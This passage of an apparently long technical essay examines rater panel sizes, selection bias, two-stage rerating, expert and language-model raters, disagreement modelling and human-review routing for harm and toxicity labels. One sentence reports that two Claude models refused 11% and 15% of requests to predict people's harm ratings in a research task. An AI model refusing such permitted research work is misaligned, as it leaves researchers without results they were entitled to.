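| 4,000 texts, majority vote of three labels | 80.4 |
| 10,000 texts, one label each, then two more labels for 1,000 suspicious ones | 81.6 |
| 12,000 texts with the dataset's final labels, which cost far more | 82.0 |

The majority vote did worst on every task and with every model. Training a classifier already averages the labels of similar texts, so paying for three labels per text duplicates that work. Even the final labels improved on single labels by only half a point. However, these scores measure how well a model reproduces the dataset's labels, so they don't show the effect of any skew in those labels.

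Small panels may also be enough for training on soft labels. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) uses the DICES set of 990 conversations, each rated by at least 58 people. It reports that three raters per conversation were enough for 90% of the improvement on one measure of how well a model predicts the split between raters. The paper cautions that this result may depend on the task having only two answers, "safe" and "unsafe".

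#### Comparing two models

Research on toxicity and safety ratings has mostly examined how many raters a developer needs to tell which of two models is better. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated one model that answers exactly as people do and another that answers partly at random, then looked for the fewest ratings needed to tell the two apart reliably.

They compared the models with people on several metrics. Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's most common answer matches the raters' most common answer. Total variation measures how far the proportions of a model's answers are from those of the raters' answers. The table gives the smallest budget they tested that was sufficient, and the best number of raters per item at that budget.

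| Dataset | Accuracy: ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: ratings | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic social media comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive texts rated in 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for a wider audience, Korn and Welty (2026) say that one, three or five raters per item are often too few and that researchers often need more than ten. That advice applies to measuring the range of opinion, but one or two raters per item worked best for accuracy on these three datasets.

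The large panels in the last column also cover few items, since 1,000 ratings at 120 per item are enough for only eight comments. Eight comments suffice in the simulation because the worse model's random answers affect every kind of item. A real model that fails only on comments about religion could look perfect on eight comments about other things. The study's confidence intervals for total variation were also narrowest with smaller panels, of five to seven raters per item on these datasets.

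Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) ran simulations based on toxicity and offensiveness ratings in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They concluded that even 1,000 items need at least 25 raters each when the measure is the average distance between a model's ratings and people's. That is 25,000 ratings, far more than the budgets in the table. Much of the increase is probably because their main simulations used smaller differences between the models, which take more ratings to detect. They also warn that significance tests account for sampling error but not for an unrepresentative sample, so a skewed sample can produce a highly significant wrong answer.

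Both studies treated every rating as independent, although most raters judge many items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tracked who gave each rating and found that ignoring this makes results look too certain. In the toxicity dataset, the same raters had judged all 20 comments in a batch. Keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500. A strict rater raises the scores of all 20 comments in a batch, so those ratings contain less information than 20 ratings from 20 people.

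This study also casts doubt on the rule that accuracy needs only one rater per item. When the researchers resampled the real DICES ratings instead of simulating ratings from a fitted distribution, 40 raters per conversation worked best for accuracy. One rater was still enough on the toxicity data, but that dataset has only five ratings per comment. When they cut DICES to five raters per conversation, its results resembled those for the toxicity data. Small panels may therefore look better partly because some datasets have few raters to draw from.

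#### Finding the most harmful items

None of these studies tested selection by score, but the example with normal distributions gives some idea of what to expect. Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 ratings and wants the 100 most harmful comments from a practically unlimited supply, perhaps for a test set.

| Raters per comment | Comments rated | Average score of the top 100 | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
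| 1 | 10,000 | 3.77 | 1.88 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 3.20 | 1.83 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2.61 | 1.63 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2.19 | 1.41 |

Using one rater per comment selects the most harmful set, because it allows more comments to be labeled and a larger pool contains more extreme ones. It also gives the most exaggerated scores. If the individual variance were 1 instead of 0.5, two raters per comment would do slightly better than one (1.71 compared with 1.69). A forum's moderators can't use fewer raters per comment to get a larger pool, since they have to judge the comments that users post.

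### Which items deserve several raters

Moderators can still decide which of those comments should get extra raters. The value of another rating usually falls quickly. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) measured this with emotion labels in dialogue, by predicting how one more rater would label the same utterance. On two of its three collections, seeing one other rater's vote raised the probability the forecast gave to the correct answer by about 80% on average, and seeing a second vote raised it by a further 20–25%. On the third, the gains were about 20% and 7%.

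If each further vote on an item is expected to help less than the last, the best policy is to give the next vote to the item where it is expected to help most. Wen, Zhang and Tan tested rules of this kind, which beat spreading votes evenly on two collections but not on the third. A rule can also get better at predicting another rater from the same pool by learning the pool's skew, so a rule that predicts well need not bring harm scores closer to their target.

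For a yes-or-no question, contested items need the most raters. Estimating the share of people who object to a comment, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, takes 25 raters if the true share is 50%, but only nine if it is 10% or 90%. A platform that hides only the highest-scoring comments needs extra ratings only for those that could plausibly fall on either side of its cutoff.

Concentrating ratings near the cutoff can greatly reduce the number needed. In the example with normal distributions, suppose one rater judges each of 10,000 comments, five more judge each of the 500 highest-scoring ones, and the platform hides the 100 with the highest average of all six ratings. The hidden comments have a true average of about 2.1. Having five people rate every comment would give about the same result but take 50,000 ratings instead of 12,500.

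Chen and colleagues chose their 1,000 suspicious texts differently. They trained a model on the single labels and picked the texts whose labels it rated least likely (those with the largest loss). Collecting more labels for these texts raised the average score on offensive language by only 0.1 points over single labels, and lowered the score of the largest of the three models from 86.0 to 85.4. A method that adjusts for label errors during training, without any new labels, averaged 81.8.

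Large loss is also a poor guide to errors that a whole pool of raters shares. In the invented forum where raters call 60% of friendly dialect comments toxic, the classifier gives those comments a score of 0.60. The loss is then 0.51 for the mistaken "toxic" labels and 0.92 for the correct "not toxic" ones, so the correct labels are sent for relabelling first. If two more raters from the same pool labelled each of those comments, both would choose "toxic" 36% of the time and outvote the correct label.

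### Rating the selected items again

Extra ratings improve the choice of comments, but the ratings used for choosing still overstate the harm. The 100 comments selected with 12,500 ratings have an average score of about 3.3 and a true average of 2.1. Two-stage rating gives a better estimate:

1. Select items on the first ratings.
2. Ask new raters to judge the selected items.
3. Estimate how harmful these items are from the new ratings alone.

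The new raters' individual errors did not affect which items the platform selected. Among the selected items, these errors are as likely to lower a rating as to raise it, so they average out. The first raters' errors do not average out, because an item was more likely to be selected if its first rating was too high.

Pool skew survives this procedure when the new raters come from the same pool. If a platform selects the top 1% on one rating per item, the different estimates are:

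| Ratings of the selected items | Average |
|---|---|
| The first ratings, used for selection | 3.77 |
| New ratings from the same pool | 2.83 |
| New ratings from a pool with no skew | 1.88 |

The drop from 3.77 to 2.83 reflects the individual error that selection had favoured, and the drop from 2.83 to 1.88 reflects the first pool's skew. A second pool with its own skew would still give about 1.88 if that skew were unrelated to the first pool's and averaged zero over all items. Having both pools rate the selected items therefore shows roughly how much of the exaggeration comes from each source.

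This takes little work because few items need rerating. Having ten new raters judge each of the 194 comments that three raters had unanimously called harmful would take 1,940 ratings, compared with 30,000 in the first round. On average, about 63% of the new ratings would be "harmful", the true figure, with a standard error of about one percentage point if different people rated each comment. Averaging all 13 ratings per comment would give 72%, because the comments were selected for having three "harmful" ratings in the first round.

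The new ratings lose this advantage if the platform selects on them again. Suppose it keeps only the comments, out of the 194, that at least nine of the ten new raters called harmful. About 55 remain, and their new ratings average 95%, while their true average is 89%. The platform would need a third set of ratings to get an unbiased estimate for these 55.

The second round should use different people. Someone who judges the same comment twice may correct a slip but will usually give the same answer, as Gordon and colleagues found even for contested comments. It is also sensible to hide the first ratings from the new raters and mix in randomly chosen comments, so that a long run of harsh ones doesn't shift their standards.

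Relabelling by majority vote, as Chen and colleagues did, isn't this kind of independent check because the first label still counts as one of the votes. If each rater is wrong 10% of the time, two new raters will fail to overturn a wrong first label 19% of the time. Three new labels would produce a wrong majority in under 3% of cases, but this requires one more rating per text. Keeping the first label makes more sense when the aim is only to improve a training set, because many of the suspicious labels are correct.

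The same procedure works for a classifier's scores. Welbl and colleagues did something similar when they asked people to rate generated texts that Perspective had scored as highly toxic. To estimate how much harmful text the classifier missed, people also have to rate a sample of the low-scoring texts.

### Experts

Experts should make fewer mistakes than other raters when applying a policy they know well. But if the target is the average opinion of a platform's users, experts' training may move their ratings away from it.

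Experts also disagree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists independently rated 360 answers from four language models to invented messages about mental health. They used the same scoring guide, which covered eight aspects of safety and quality. Their intraclass correlations, which measure the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The researchers give 0.40 as the usual minimum.

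The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm and least about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Their average ratings differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each described a consistent approach. One put safety first, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasized cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists differ in their principles, and that neither averaging the ratings nor recruiting more raters can resolve the disagreement.

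Recruiting more psychiatrists would still make the average more precise. If the correlations describe a single psychiatrist's rating, the average of three has a reliability between 0.22 and 0.56 as a measure of the profession's average view. A reliability of 0.80 would take about ten psychiatrists for the aspect the three agreed on most and 42 for the one they agreed on least. Even a very precise average can't show which approach is right, and an answer that scores well on average may not satisfy any of the three psychiatrists.

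Three people are too few to show how common each approach is among psychiatrists. Part of the disagreement may be easier to fix than the interviews suggest. A constant difference in strictness can produce a large gap between two raters' averages, but subtracting each rater's average from their scores removes it. Intraclass correlations are also low when the rated answers hardly differ in quality, which is possible with answers from four mainstream models. These explanations fit the wide disagreement about suicide less well, because a constant difference in strictness would affect every subject equally.

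This makes expert labels an uncertain standard for judging a crowd. For example, Aroyo and colleagues also obtained safety labels for the 350 DICES conversations from trust and safety experts. Judging whether a chatbot's answer is safe differs from judging whether it is good clinical care, so these experts may agree with each other more than the psychiatrists did. Having two of them independently label the same conversations would show whether they do.

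### Language models as raters

Language models can rate millions of items for much less than people charge, so a developer can afford many ratings per item. Averaging repeated ratings from the same model reduces only the random variation in its answers. If the model has learned to misread some kind of item, the error recurs in every rating and stays in the average, just as an error shared by a whole pool of human raters would.

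Using several models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Oesterling and colleagues note that language models often disagree about whether an answer is safe, so they don't share all their errors. But companies train their models on overlapping text and often on similar human judgments, so the models probably all share some of the skew.

Evidence from another field suggests that agreement between models can be misleading. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had people and language models label 90 items about astronomy research. The two human raters, a non-expert and a professional annotation team, had a kappa of 0.17. Two models from different companies, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had a kappa of 0.60, and every pair of models agreed more than any model did with either human rater. Some of the highest kappas came from models that used only two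 of the available labels, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used all of them.

The paper warns that a developer who measured reliability by comparing models with each other would get a figure about three times as high as one based on comparing models with people. It can't show that the models shared errors, because the human raters barely agreed with each other and so are a poor standard too. Its 90 items are also about astronomy, so they don't show how models judge harm. But shared errors would produce high agreement between models. Suppose the target judgments have a variance of 1, the errors that models share have a variance of 0.9, and each model's own errors have a variance of 0.1. Two models' scores then correlate at 0.95, but each score's reliability is only 0.5, and averaging any number of such models raises it no higher than 0.53.

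Language models are therefore better suited to the first stage of two-stage rating than to the second. A model can score every comment, and people can then judge the highest-scoring ones and a random sample of the rest. The human ratings will expose errors that only the model makes, but not a skew it learned from people like these raters.

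## Modelling disagreement and using it when selecting

A model that estimates how harmful an item is can also estimate how much people would disagree about it. Some models predict each rater's answer, some predict the verdict of a panel the user puts together, and others predict the spread of answers without linking them to particular raters.

### One output per rater

*Dealing with Disagreements* compares three designs for predicting individual raters' labels, all built on BERT:

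- Ensemble: every rater gets a separate copy of BERT, which learns from that rater's labels alone.
- Multi-label: all raters share one BERT and one final layer, which has an output for each of them.
- Multi-task: all raters share one BERT, but each has their own final layer.

Most raters see only a fraction of the items, so training counts errors only where a rater gave a label. To reach a single decision, the model takes a majority vote over all its outputs, including those for raters who never saw the item.

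The researchers tested the designs on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen raters had labelled these posts for hate speech, with about three labels per post. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 100 when both are perfect.

| Model | F1, majority labels | F1, individual labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 57.3 | – | 21 minutes |
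| Ensemble | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158 minutes |
| Multi-label | 56.9 | 60.7 | 23 minutes |
| Multi-task | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22 minutes |

The multi-task model did best because each rater's layer used what the model's shared part had learned from all the raters. It also had plenty of data, with an average of 4,807 labels from each rater.

With fewer labels per rater, the advantage disappears. On Reddit posts that 82 people had labelled for six emotions, the multi-task model beat the majority-label model on only two. When the researchers kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels, the multi-task model did better on four emotions, but each time by less than one point, which is smaller than the variation between training runs. Rare categories still have few examples, since a rater who finds fear in 1.6% of posts supplies only 16 examples of it per 1,000 labels. The same shortage may explain the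 per-rater model's poor results on HateXplain. Training one model per group of like-minded raters, as in *Beyond Majority Voting*, eases this shortage and takes less computing time than training one per rater.

The predicted votes also give an estimate of disagreement. If half of them are "hateful", the model predicts that raters will split evenly. On the Gab posts, the variance of these votes followed the raters' actual disagreement more closely than an ordinary classifier's confidence did. The variance, which can be at most 0.25, also helped flag errors, averaging 0.05 when the majority prediction was right and 0.17 when it was wrong.

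However, a developer who only wants to know how contested an item is may not need per-rater outputs. The researchers trained a plain model to predict the amount of disagreement directly, and it did about as well as the per-rater model. Predicted votes are also not a reliable guide to single posts. Every rater who saw the post "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" called it hateful, but only 44% of the per-rater model's outputs labelled it that way.

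### A jury that the user chooses

A per-rater model still leaves open whose predicted votes should count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, leave that choice to the user:

1. They train a model to predict how any rater in a dataset would judge a text, using the text, the rater's identity and the rater's characteristics. It works much like a system that predicts how a viewer will like a film.
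2. The user fills the seats of a jury by characteristics, for example six women and six men.
3. The program draws raters who fit the seats, predicts each one's rating and averages the predictions.
4. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median of the juries' averages.

Two deaf raters gave the comment about the deaf cashier 3 and 4 out of 4, and three hearing raters gave it 1, 0 and 1. If the model predicted these same scores and the platform hid comments with an average of 2 or more, a jury of 12 with five deaf members would give the comment an average of 1.85, so it would stay up. With six deaf members, the average would be 2.08 and the platform would hide it. The program can search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a decision.

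Gordon, Patel and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for judging toxic comments. Compared with the original rater pool, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. They changed 14% of the decisions, though this figure doesn't measure whether the new decisions were better.

The jury model's average error in predicting a juror's rating was 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model of combined labels. Some improvement was almost inevitable, because the standard model makes the same prediction for every juror and can't be right about all of them when they disagree. The jury model also predicted the raters' combined labels better, with an error of 0.27 instead of 0.41, which is more impressive.

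Simulated juries don't add real people, though. Suppose 20 raters from one group rate a comment, and their ratings have a standard deviation of one point. Their average then estimates the group's view with a standard error of 0.22 points, however many juries the program draws. Giving a small group many seats therefore has the same drawback as giving its votes extra weight, and it also relies on the model having learned the group's views.

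### A predicted distribution

Other models predict how many people would give each answer. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) train a language model to give a label, its reasons and a confidence that should match the share of raters who chose that label. If three of five raters call a tweet offensive, the ideal answer is "offensive" with a confidence of 0.6. If the model answers "offensive" with a confidence of 0.9, it is off by 0.3 and gets a calibration reward of 0.7 out of 1. Lu and colleagues report that this training brings confidence closer to the raters' agreement without making the labels less accurate.

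With about five raters per item, the training target is only a rough estimate. If 80% of people would call a tweet offensive, five random raters will be unanimous 33% of the time, and training then pushes the model toward complete confidence. Averaging over similar tweets can correct this if the model has seen enough of them, as it does for ordinary soft labels.

#### Why people prefer different answers

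Disagreement also affects reward models, which learn from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets of such comparisons. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. Raters preferred different answers on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs with only ties and slight preferences.

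The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted them by likely cause. A pair can have several causes.

| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer is longer or more detailed | 38% | 44% |
| The answers have different formats | 20% | 32% |
| The request is unclear | 20% | 22% |
| An answer contains errors | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
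| The answers refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| The answers assume different expertise | 10% | 10% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Doubts about what the model can do | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preferences and not from raters' mistakes. Their method can't establish this, because none of its categories covers raters' mistakes. The "Errors" category refers to errors in the answers, and a rater's wrong click can't be detected from the text. Most pairs of answers probably differ somewhat in length or format, whether or not raters disagree. Sorting a sample of pairs that raters agreed on into the same categories would show whether such differences are more common when raters disagree.

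Slips could produce a lot of this disagreement. If four raters share a preference but each clicks the wrong answer 12% of the time, roughly the average rate that the disagreement deconvolution found for toxicity, they will disagree on 40% of pairs. Slips are a less convincing explanation when raters strongly prefer opposite answers. That happened on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, so real differences in preference are still common.

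#### How reward models score divisive pairs

The usual reward model, called a Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a single number. It predicts raters' preferences from the difference between two answers' numbers, using the formula with which Aouad and colleagues simulated noisy labels. If people split evenly, the two rewards should be equal. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models behave this way, and also tested models that predict an answer's helpfulness rating directly. The clearest figures come from a model of the second type, trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings:

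| Pairs of answers | Average gap between the two rewards |
|---|---|
| Raters agree on the better answer | 1.57 |
| Raters strongly prefer different answers | 1.34 |
| All divisive pairs | 1.22 |
| Raters agree that it is a tie | 0.86 |

The gap between two answers' rewards is always the higher minus the lower, so random errors alone keep its average above zero, even for ties. After subtracting the average gap for ties, pairs where raters strongly preferred opposite answers still have about two-thirds of the gap of undisputed pairs. A developer who uses this model to choose answers would therefore see one answer score clearly higher on many questions of taste. Training on every rater's label made the gaps smaller for all kinds of pairs, but it didn't make the models better at separating divisive pairs from undisputed ones.

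Zhang and colleagues instead trained models that predict a distribution of rewards for each answer, so an answer can have both a high average and a wide spread. These models distinguished divisive pairs of answers from undisputed ones better than standard reward models did, with a ROC AUC 0.16 higher. They also found that language models used as judges pick clear winners on divisive prompts, which penalizes systems that refuse an unsafe request or ask for clarification of an unclear one.

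### Past labels or demographics

To predict one person's judgment, a model can use facts such as the person's age and nationality, or what they have said about other items. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on learning from disagreement in which several teams tested both. None of the competition's four tasks was about harm. The table compares the best system with a baseline that always gives the most common answer. For sarcasm and paraphrase, which use graded scales, the error is the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings, as a share of the scale.

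| Task | Raters | Baseline error | Best system's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this reply ironic? | 506 | 32% | 29% |
| How sarcastic is this reply? | 872 | 24% | 16% |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 4 | 36% | 8% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 4 | 35% | 12% |

The large improvements on the last two tasks come from unusually rich data. The same four people labelled almost every item and explained their answers, and the leading systems used those explanations. Toxicity datasets usually look more like the irony data, which has hundreds of raters and few labels from each. On the irony data, only the winning system was significantly better than the baseline. The sarcasm data had even fewer labels per rater, about 37 compared with 186 for irony, but its six-point scale may make up for this by showing how strict each rater is.

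Systems built on large language models predicted a rater's labels better from the rater's past labels than from demographics. The winning team found that including examples of a rater's earlier answers greatly improved its predictions, while demographics made almost no difference. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the runner-up system, which also relied on earlier answers and then combined its predictions for individual raters into soft labels. It used ten examples per rater, and results were more consistent when the examples were chosen to cover the rater's different labels than when they were chosen at random. One team with a smaller model did benefit from demographics, especially nationality and ethnicity.

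This ranking makes sense because a person's earlier answers already reflect any influence of their background, along with everything else that makes them strict or lenient. But every rater in the competition's test data also appeared in the training data. For a new user with no past labels, a platform may have only demographic information.

#### Personal predictions on PluriHarms

The PluriHarms ratings allow a similar comparison for harm. Li and colleagues gave language models 100 rated prompts as examples and asked them to predict people's ratings of the other 50. These are the results for GPT-4.1, on the scale from 0 to 100:

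| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Average error |
|---|---|
| No ratings | 26.3 points |
| The raters' average ratings | 25.4 points |
| A written summary of the person's values | 23.3 points |
| The person's own ratings | 19.6 points |

All 13 general-purpose models that received examples did better with a person's own ratings than with average ratings. GPT-5 had the lowest error, at 19.5 points, compared with 25.6 when given averages. The remaining error includes raters' slips, which no model could predict. Two Claude models refused 11% and 15% of the requests, so a platform would need another way to score those items.

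Much of the improvement may come from learning how strict each person is. Gordon, Patel and colleagues cite an earlier result that adding a constant for each rater makes a toxicity model's predictions for individuals far more accurate. This would bring predictions closer to a person's ratings without changing which prompts are predicted to seem most harmful to that person. So we can't tell from the PluriHarms errors how much personal predictions would improve a selection. The personal predictions also required 100 ratings from each person, which is reasonable for a moderator but a lot to ask of an ordinary user.

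### Shrinking scores by different amounts

A disagreement estimate can change which items a platform selects because it shows which scores are least reliable. Shrinkage corrects a score with the formula for regressional Goodhart, which multiplies the score's distance from the average by its reliability. If some scores are noisier than others, each score's reliability depends on its own noise variance.

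Suppose target judgments have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and two comments have these scores:

| Comment | Score | Noise variance | Share of the score kept | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 1.0 | 50% | 1.25 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.2 | 83% | 1.67 |

Comment A has the higher score, but B is probably more harmful. If the platform shrank both scores by half, to 1.25 and 1.00, its forecasts would be lower but A would still rank first. The ranking can change only if the platform knows that some scores are noisier than others.

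The benefit can be large. Suppose half of all comments have a noise variance of 1 and the other half 0.2, both halves are equally harmful, and everything is normally distributed. The platform hides the top 1%.

| Ranking | True average of hidden comments | Share from the noisier half |
|---|---|---|
| By raw score | 1.91 | 85% |
| By corrected score | 2.25 | 15% |
| By the true target judgment | 2.67 | 50% |

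Correcting the scores closes almost half the gap to a perfect selection. But while raw scores fill the selection with noisy comments, corrected scores leave out most of the noisy comments that really are harmful. If the noisier half consists of comments about one minority, that group loses much of its protection. Only better measurements of the noisy half would fix this, since the platform can't tell which of those comments deserve their high scores.

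### Disagreement and uncertainty about the average

The noise variance used in shrinkage measures how far a score is likely to be from its target. When the target is an average opinion, this variance is different from how much people disagree. If 1,000 raters split evenly, disagreement is at its maximum, but the estimate that 50% of people object has a standard error of only 1.6 percentage points.

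Averaging divides the variance between individual raters by the number of raters. A divisive comment with a between-rater variance of 5 therefore has a noise variance of only 0.2 when 25 people rate it, while a less divisive comment with a between-rater variance of 1 has a noise variance of 1 when one person rates it. The divisive comment's score is more reliable, so it should shrink less.

An item's own ratings often can't give a usable estimate of its variance. When three raters agree, the observed variance is zero, so the item's score would not be shrunk. In the earlier set of 10,000 comments, three raters unanimously called 194 harmful, but about 112 of these were contested comments that half of all people would accept. A model could identify these contested comments if it had learned from similar ones which kinds divide people.

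If the platform drops every comment with high predicted disagreement, it keeps about 73 clearly harmful comments and nine mild ones, and the average share of people who object to a comment rises from 63% to 81%. But it has then dropped 112 comments to which half of all people object, while keeping nine to which only 10% object. If it instead corrected each score to its best estimate, the contested comments would get 50% and the mild ones 10%, so it would drop the mild ones first.

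When a classifier scores a comment that nobody has rated, the noise can't be estimated by dividing by the number of raters. The noise is the classifier's own error, which can be large even for comments on which everyone would agree. The ensembles of reward models described earlier measure disagreement between models, which is a sign of this kind of error, whereas a per-rater model predicts disagreement between people.

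### Sending contested items to people

A platform doesn't have to let the score decide every case. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, send some comments to a moderator. Their model predicts whether the majority would call a comment toxic and how much raters would disagree, where 0 is unanimity and 1 an even split. They then use conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's past errors into a range of plausible answers:

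1. They run the model on comments with known labels that it didn't see in training, and record how much probability it gave to the correct label each time.
2. They find the level that this probability reached in 90% of cases, for example 0.38.
3. For a new comment, they keep every label whose probability is at least that high. If the model gives "toxic" 0.55 and "not toxic" 0.45, both labels remain possible. If it gives them 0.80 and 0.20, only "toxic" remains.
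4. They calculate a similar range for the predicted disagreement.
5. They send the comment to a person if both labels remain possible, or if the disagreement range reaches a threshold that the moderator has set.

They tested the method on Jigsaw comments with at least ten raters each. The classifier would have mislabelled about 41% of the comments for which both labels remained possible. Also training it to predict disagreement barely changed this figure. The separate disagreement prediction is useful for finding comments that divide raters, because the classifier's uncertainty about its own label identified at most about 45% of them.

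The 90% guarantee applies to all comments on average, provided new comments resemble those used for calibration. It doesn't apply to the comments a platform selects. The guarantee allows errors on 10% of comments, so if a platform hides the top 1%, every one of those decisions could be wrong without breaking it. Selection also favours errors, so a platform needs to check the error rate among the hidden comments separately.

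#### When a human review is worth its cost

Disagreement may also be the wrong criterion for sending a comment to human review. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) distinguishes it from decision risk, the expected cost of acting automatically. In the main example, leaving a toxic comment up costs 5, removing a harmless one costs 1, and asking a person costs 0.5. The share of raters who call a comment toxic is used as the probability that it is toxic.

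| Share who call it toxic | Cost of leaving it up | Cost of removing it | Saved by asking a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | −0.25 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 17% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 4.50 | 0.10 | −0.40 |

Review reduces expected loss the most at 17%, where leaving the comment up and removing it have the same expected loss. At 50%, where people disagree most, review doesn't reduce expected loss, because removing the comment without review has the same expected loss as asking someone to review it.

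Yadav tested this on 142,658 comments with an inexpensive commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. A probability near 0.5 did not help find the comments that people disagree about (ROC AUC 0.46). Measuring how uncertain the model's answers were to six narrower questions, such as whether the comment is a threat or an insult, raised the ROC AUC to 0.75. But when Yadav used the same signals to reduce costs, reviewing comments with a probability near 0.5 worked best, and reviewing those with uncertain answers to the narrower questions was hardly better than choosing at random.

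The plain probability worked well partly by luck. The model was so overconfident that a probability of 0.5 corresponded to only about 24% of raters calling a comment toxic, close to the 17% at which a review is most valuable. The plain probability may not work as well for a platform with different costs or a better calibrated model. Yadav recommends first correcting the probabilities and then calculating the expected cost of each automatic decision, as in the table.

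The six questions failed on hate speech from another platform (0.52), and Perspective's own confidence was a better guide to disputed comments than the spread of its answers. When a missed toxic comment counted as only twice as bad as a wrongful removal, disagreement became the better reason for a review. The calculation weighing these two errors also assumes that a reviewer can settle whether a comment is toxic. When a comment divides people because of their values, a reviewer from the same pool may only add one more vote. In the invented forum where raters call 60% of friendly dialect comments toxic, many of those comments would go to a reviewer because the ratings look evenly split, and the reviewer would wrongly remove 60% of them.

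### Harms that only a minority notices

A platform that treats disagreement as a reason for leniency may ignore harm that only the people targeted recognize. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of 1,120 tweets about immigration and Brexit. Three Muslim immigrants in the UK and a control group of three other people labelled every tweet for hate speech. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the immigrants had called the tweet hateful and the control group had not.

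The annotators split three to three on these tweets, so a rule that gives less weight to tweets with more disagreement would give these the least. Three people can't represent all Muslim immigrants, and we can't tell from the labels which group was right. But random errors would not always go in the same direction, so it would be a mistake to treat this disagreement as noise.

If a platform instead hides everything that anyone objects to, its strictest or most careless users decide what gets hidden. The platform would also hide much of the harmless text in dialect that toxicity classifiers already flag too often.

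A predicted distribution allows something in between, because the platform can use any quantile as its harm score. Suppose everyone rates one comment 2 out of 4, while 80% of people rate another comment 1 and the other 20% rate it 4.

| Comment | Average | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives it 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |
| 80% give it 1, 20% give it 4 | 1.6 | 1 | 4 |

Ranking by the average or median puts the first comment on top, while ranking by the 90th percentile puts the second on top. Choosing the 90th percentile means that objections from slightly more than a tenth of people are enough to give a comment a high score. This is a policy decision that the platform can publish and users can challenge. With an average, the same decision is implicit in the mix of raters.

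However, high quantiles are sensitive to mistakes. If 12% of each comment's ratings are mistaken 4s, the 90th percentile is 4 for every comment. A quantile also counts a deaf person's objection to a joke about deaf people the same as an objection from someone who dislikes all jokes. With a jury, the platform can treat these objections differently because it decides who sits on the jury. It could also choose a jury that tolerates abuse, but outsiders could see that choice if it published the jury's make-up.

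Neither choice removes the need for shrinkage. Suppose a platform decides that the targeted group's average view should count, and that this view and individual raters' differences from it both have a variance of 1. With two raters from the group, the platform should keep 67% of a comment's distance from the average, and with ten raters 91%. Shrinkage would therefore still lower the scores of a small group's most serious complaints, only because few of its members were asked. Recruiting more of them is the only way to give their view full weight without also favouring errors.

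### Tests under hard selection

The results above for per-rater models, juries and reward distributions come from ordinary test items. They measure how well a model predicts people's ratings or finds disputed items, but none comes from a test in which new raters judged the most extreme items selected by such a model. As with reward model accuracy, good results on ordinary items don't guarantee good results on selected ones.

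In Yadav's ordinary sample of comments, when the commercial model gave a probability of 0.97 that a comment was toxic, only 49% of raters on average had called it toxic. The model was overconfident in general, so selection alone didn't cause the gap, but anyone who removed its highest-scoring comments would have removed many that half the raters had not called toxic. In the 2025 competition, one team generated several predictions for each item. Keeping the best-scoring prediction did not work well, but averaging them gave reliable improvements. This is weak evidence about selecting harmful items, because the team was selecting among predictions for the same item.

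Selection can also amplify errors in the disagreement estimate. In the example where half the comments are noisy, suppose the model wrongly treats one in ten of the noisy comments as precise. These are 5% of all comments but 22% of the top 1%, because their scores shrink too little. The true average of the hidden comments falls from 2.25 to 2.14, still better than the 1.91 from raw scores. Researchers could test whether real disagreement models do as well by selecting one set of items by raw scores and another by corrected scores, then having new raters judge both without knowing which is which.
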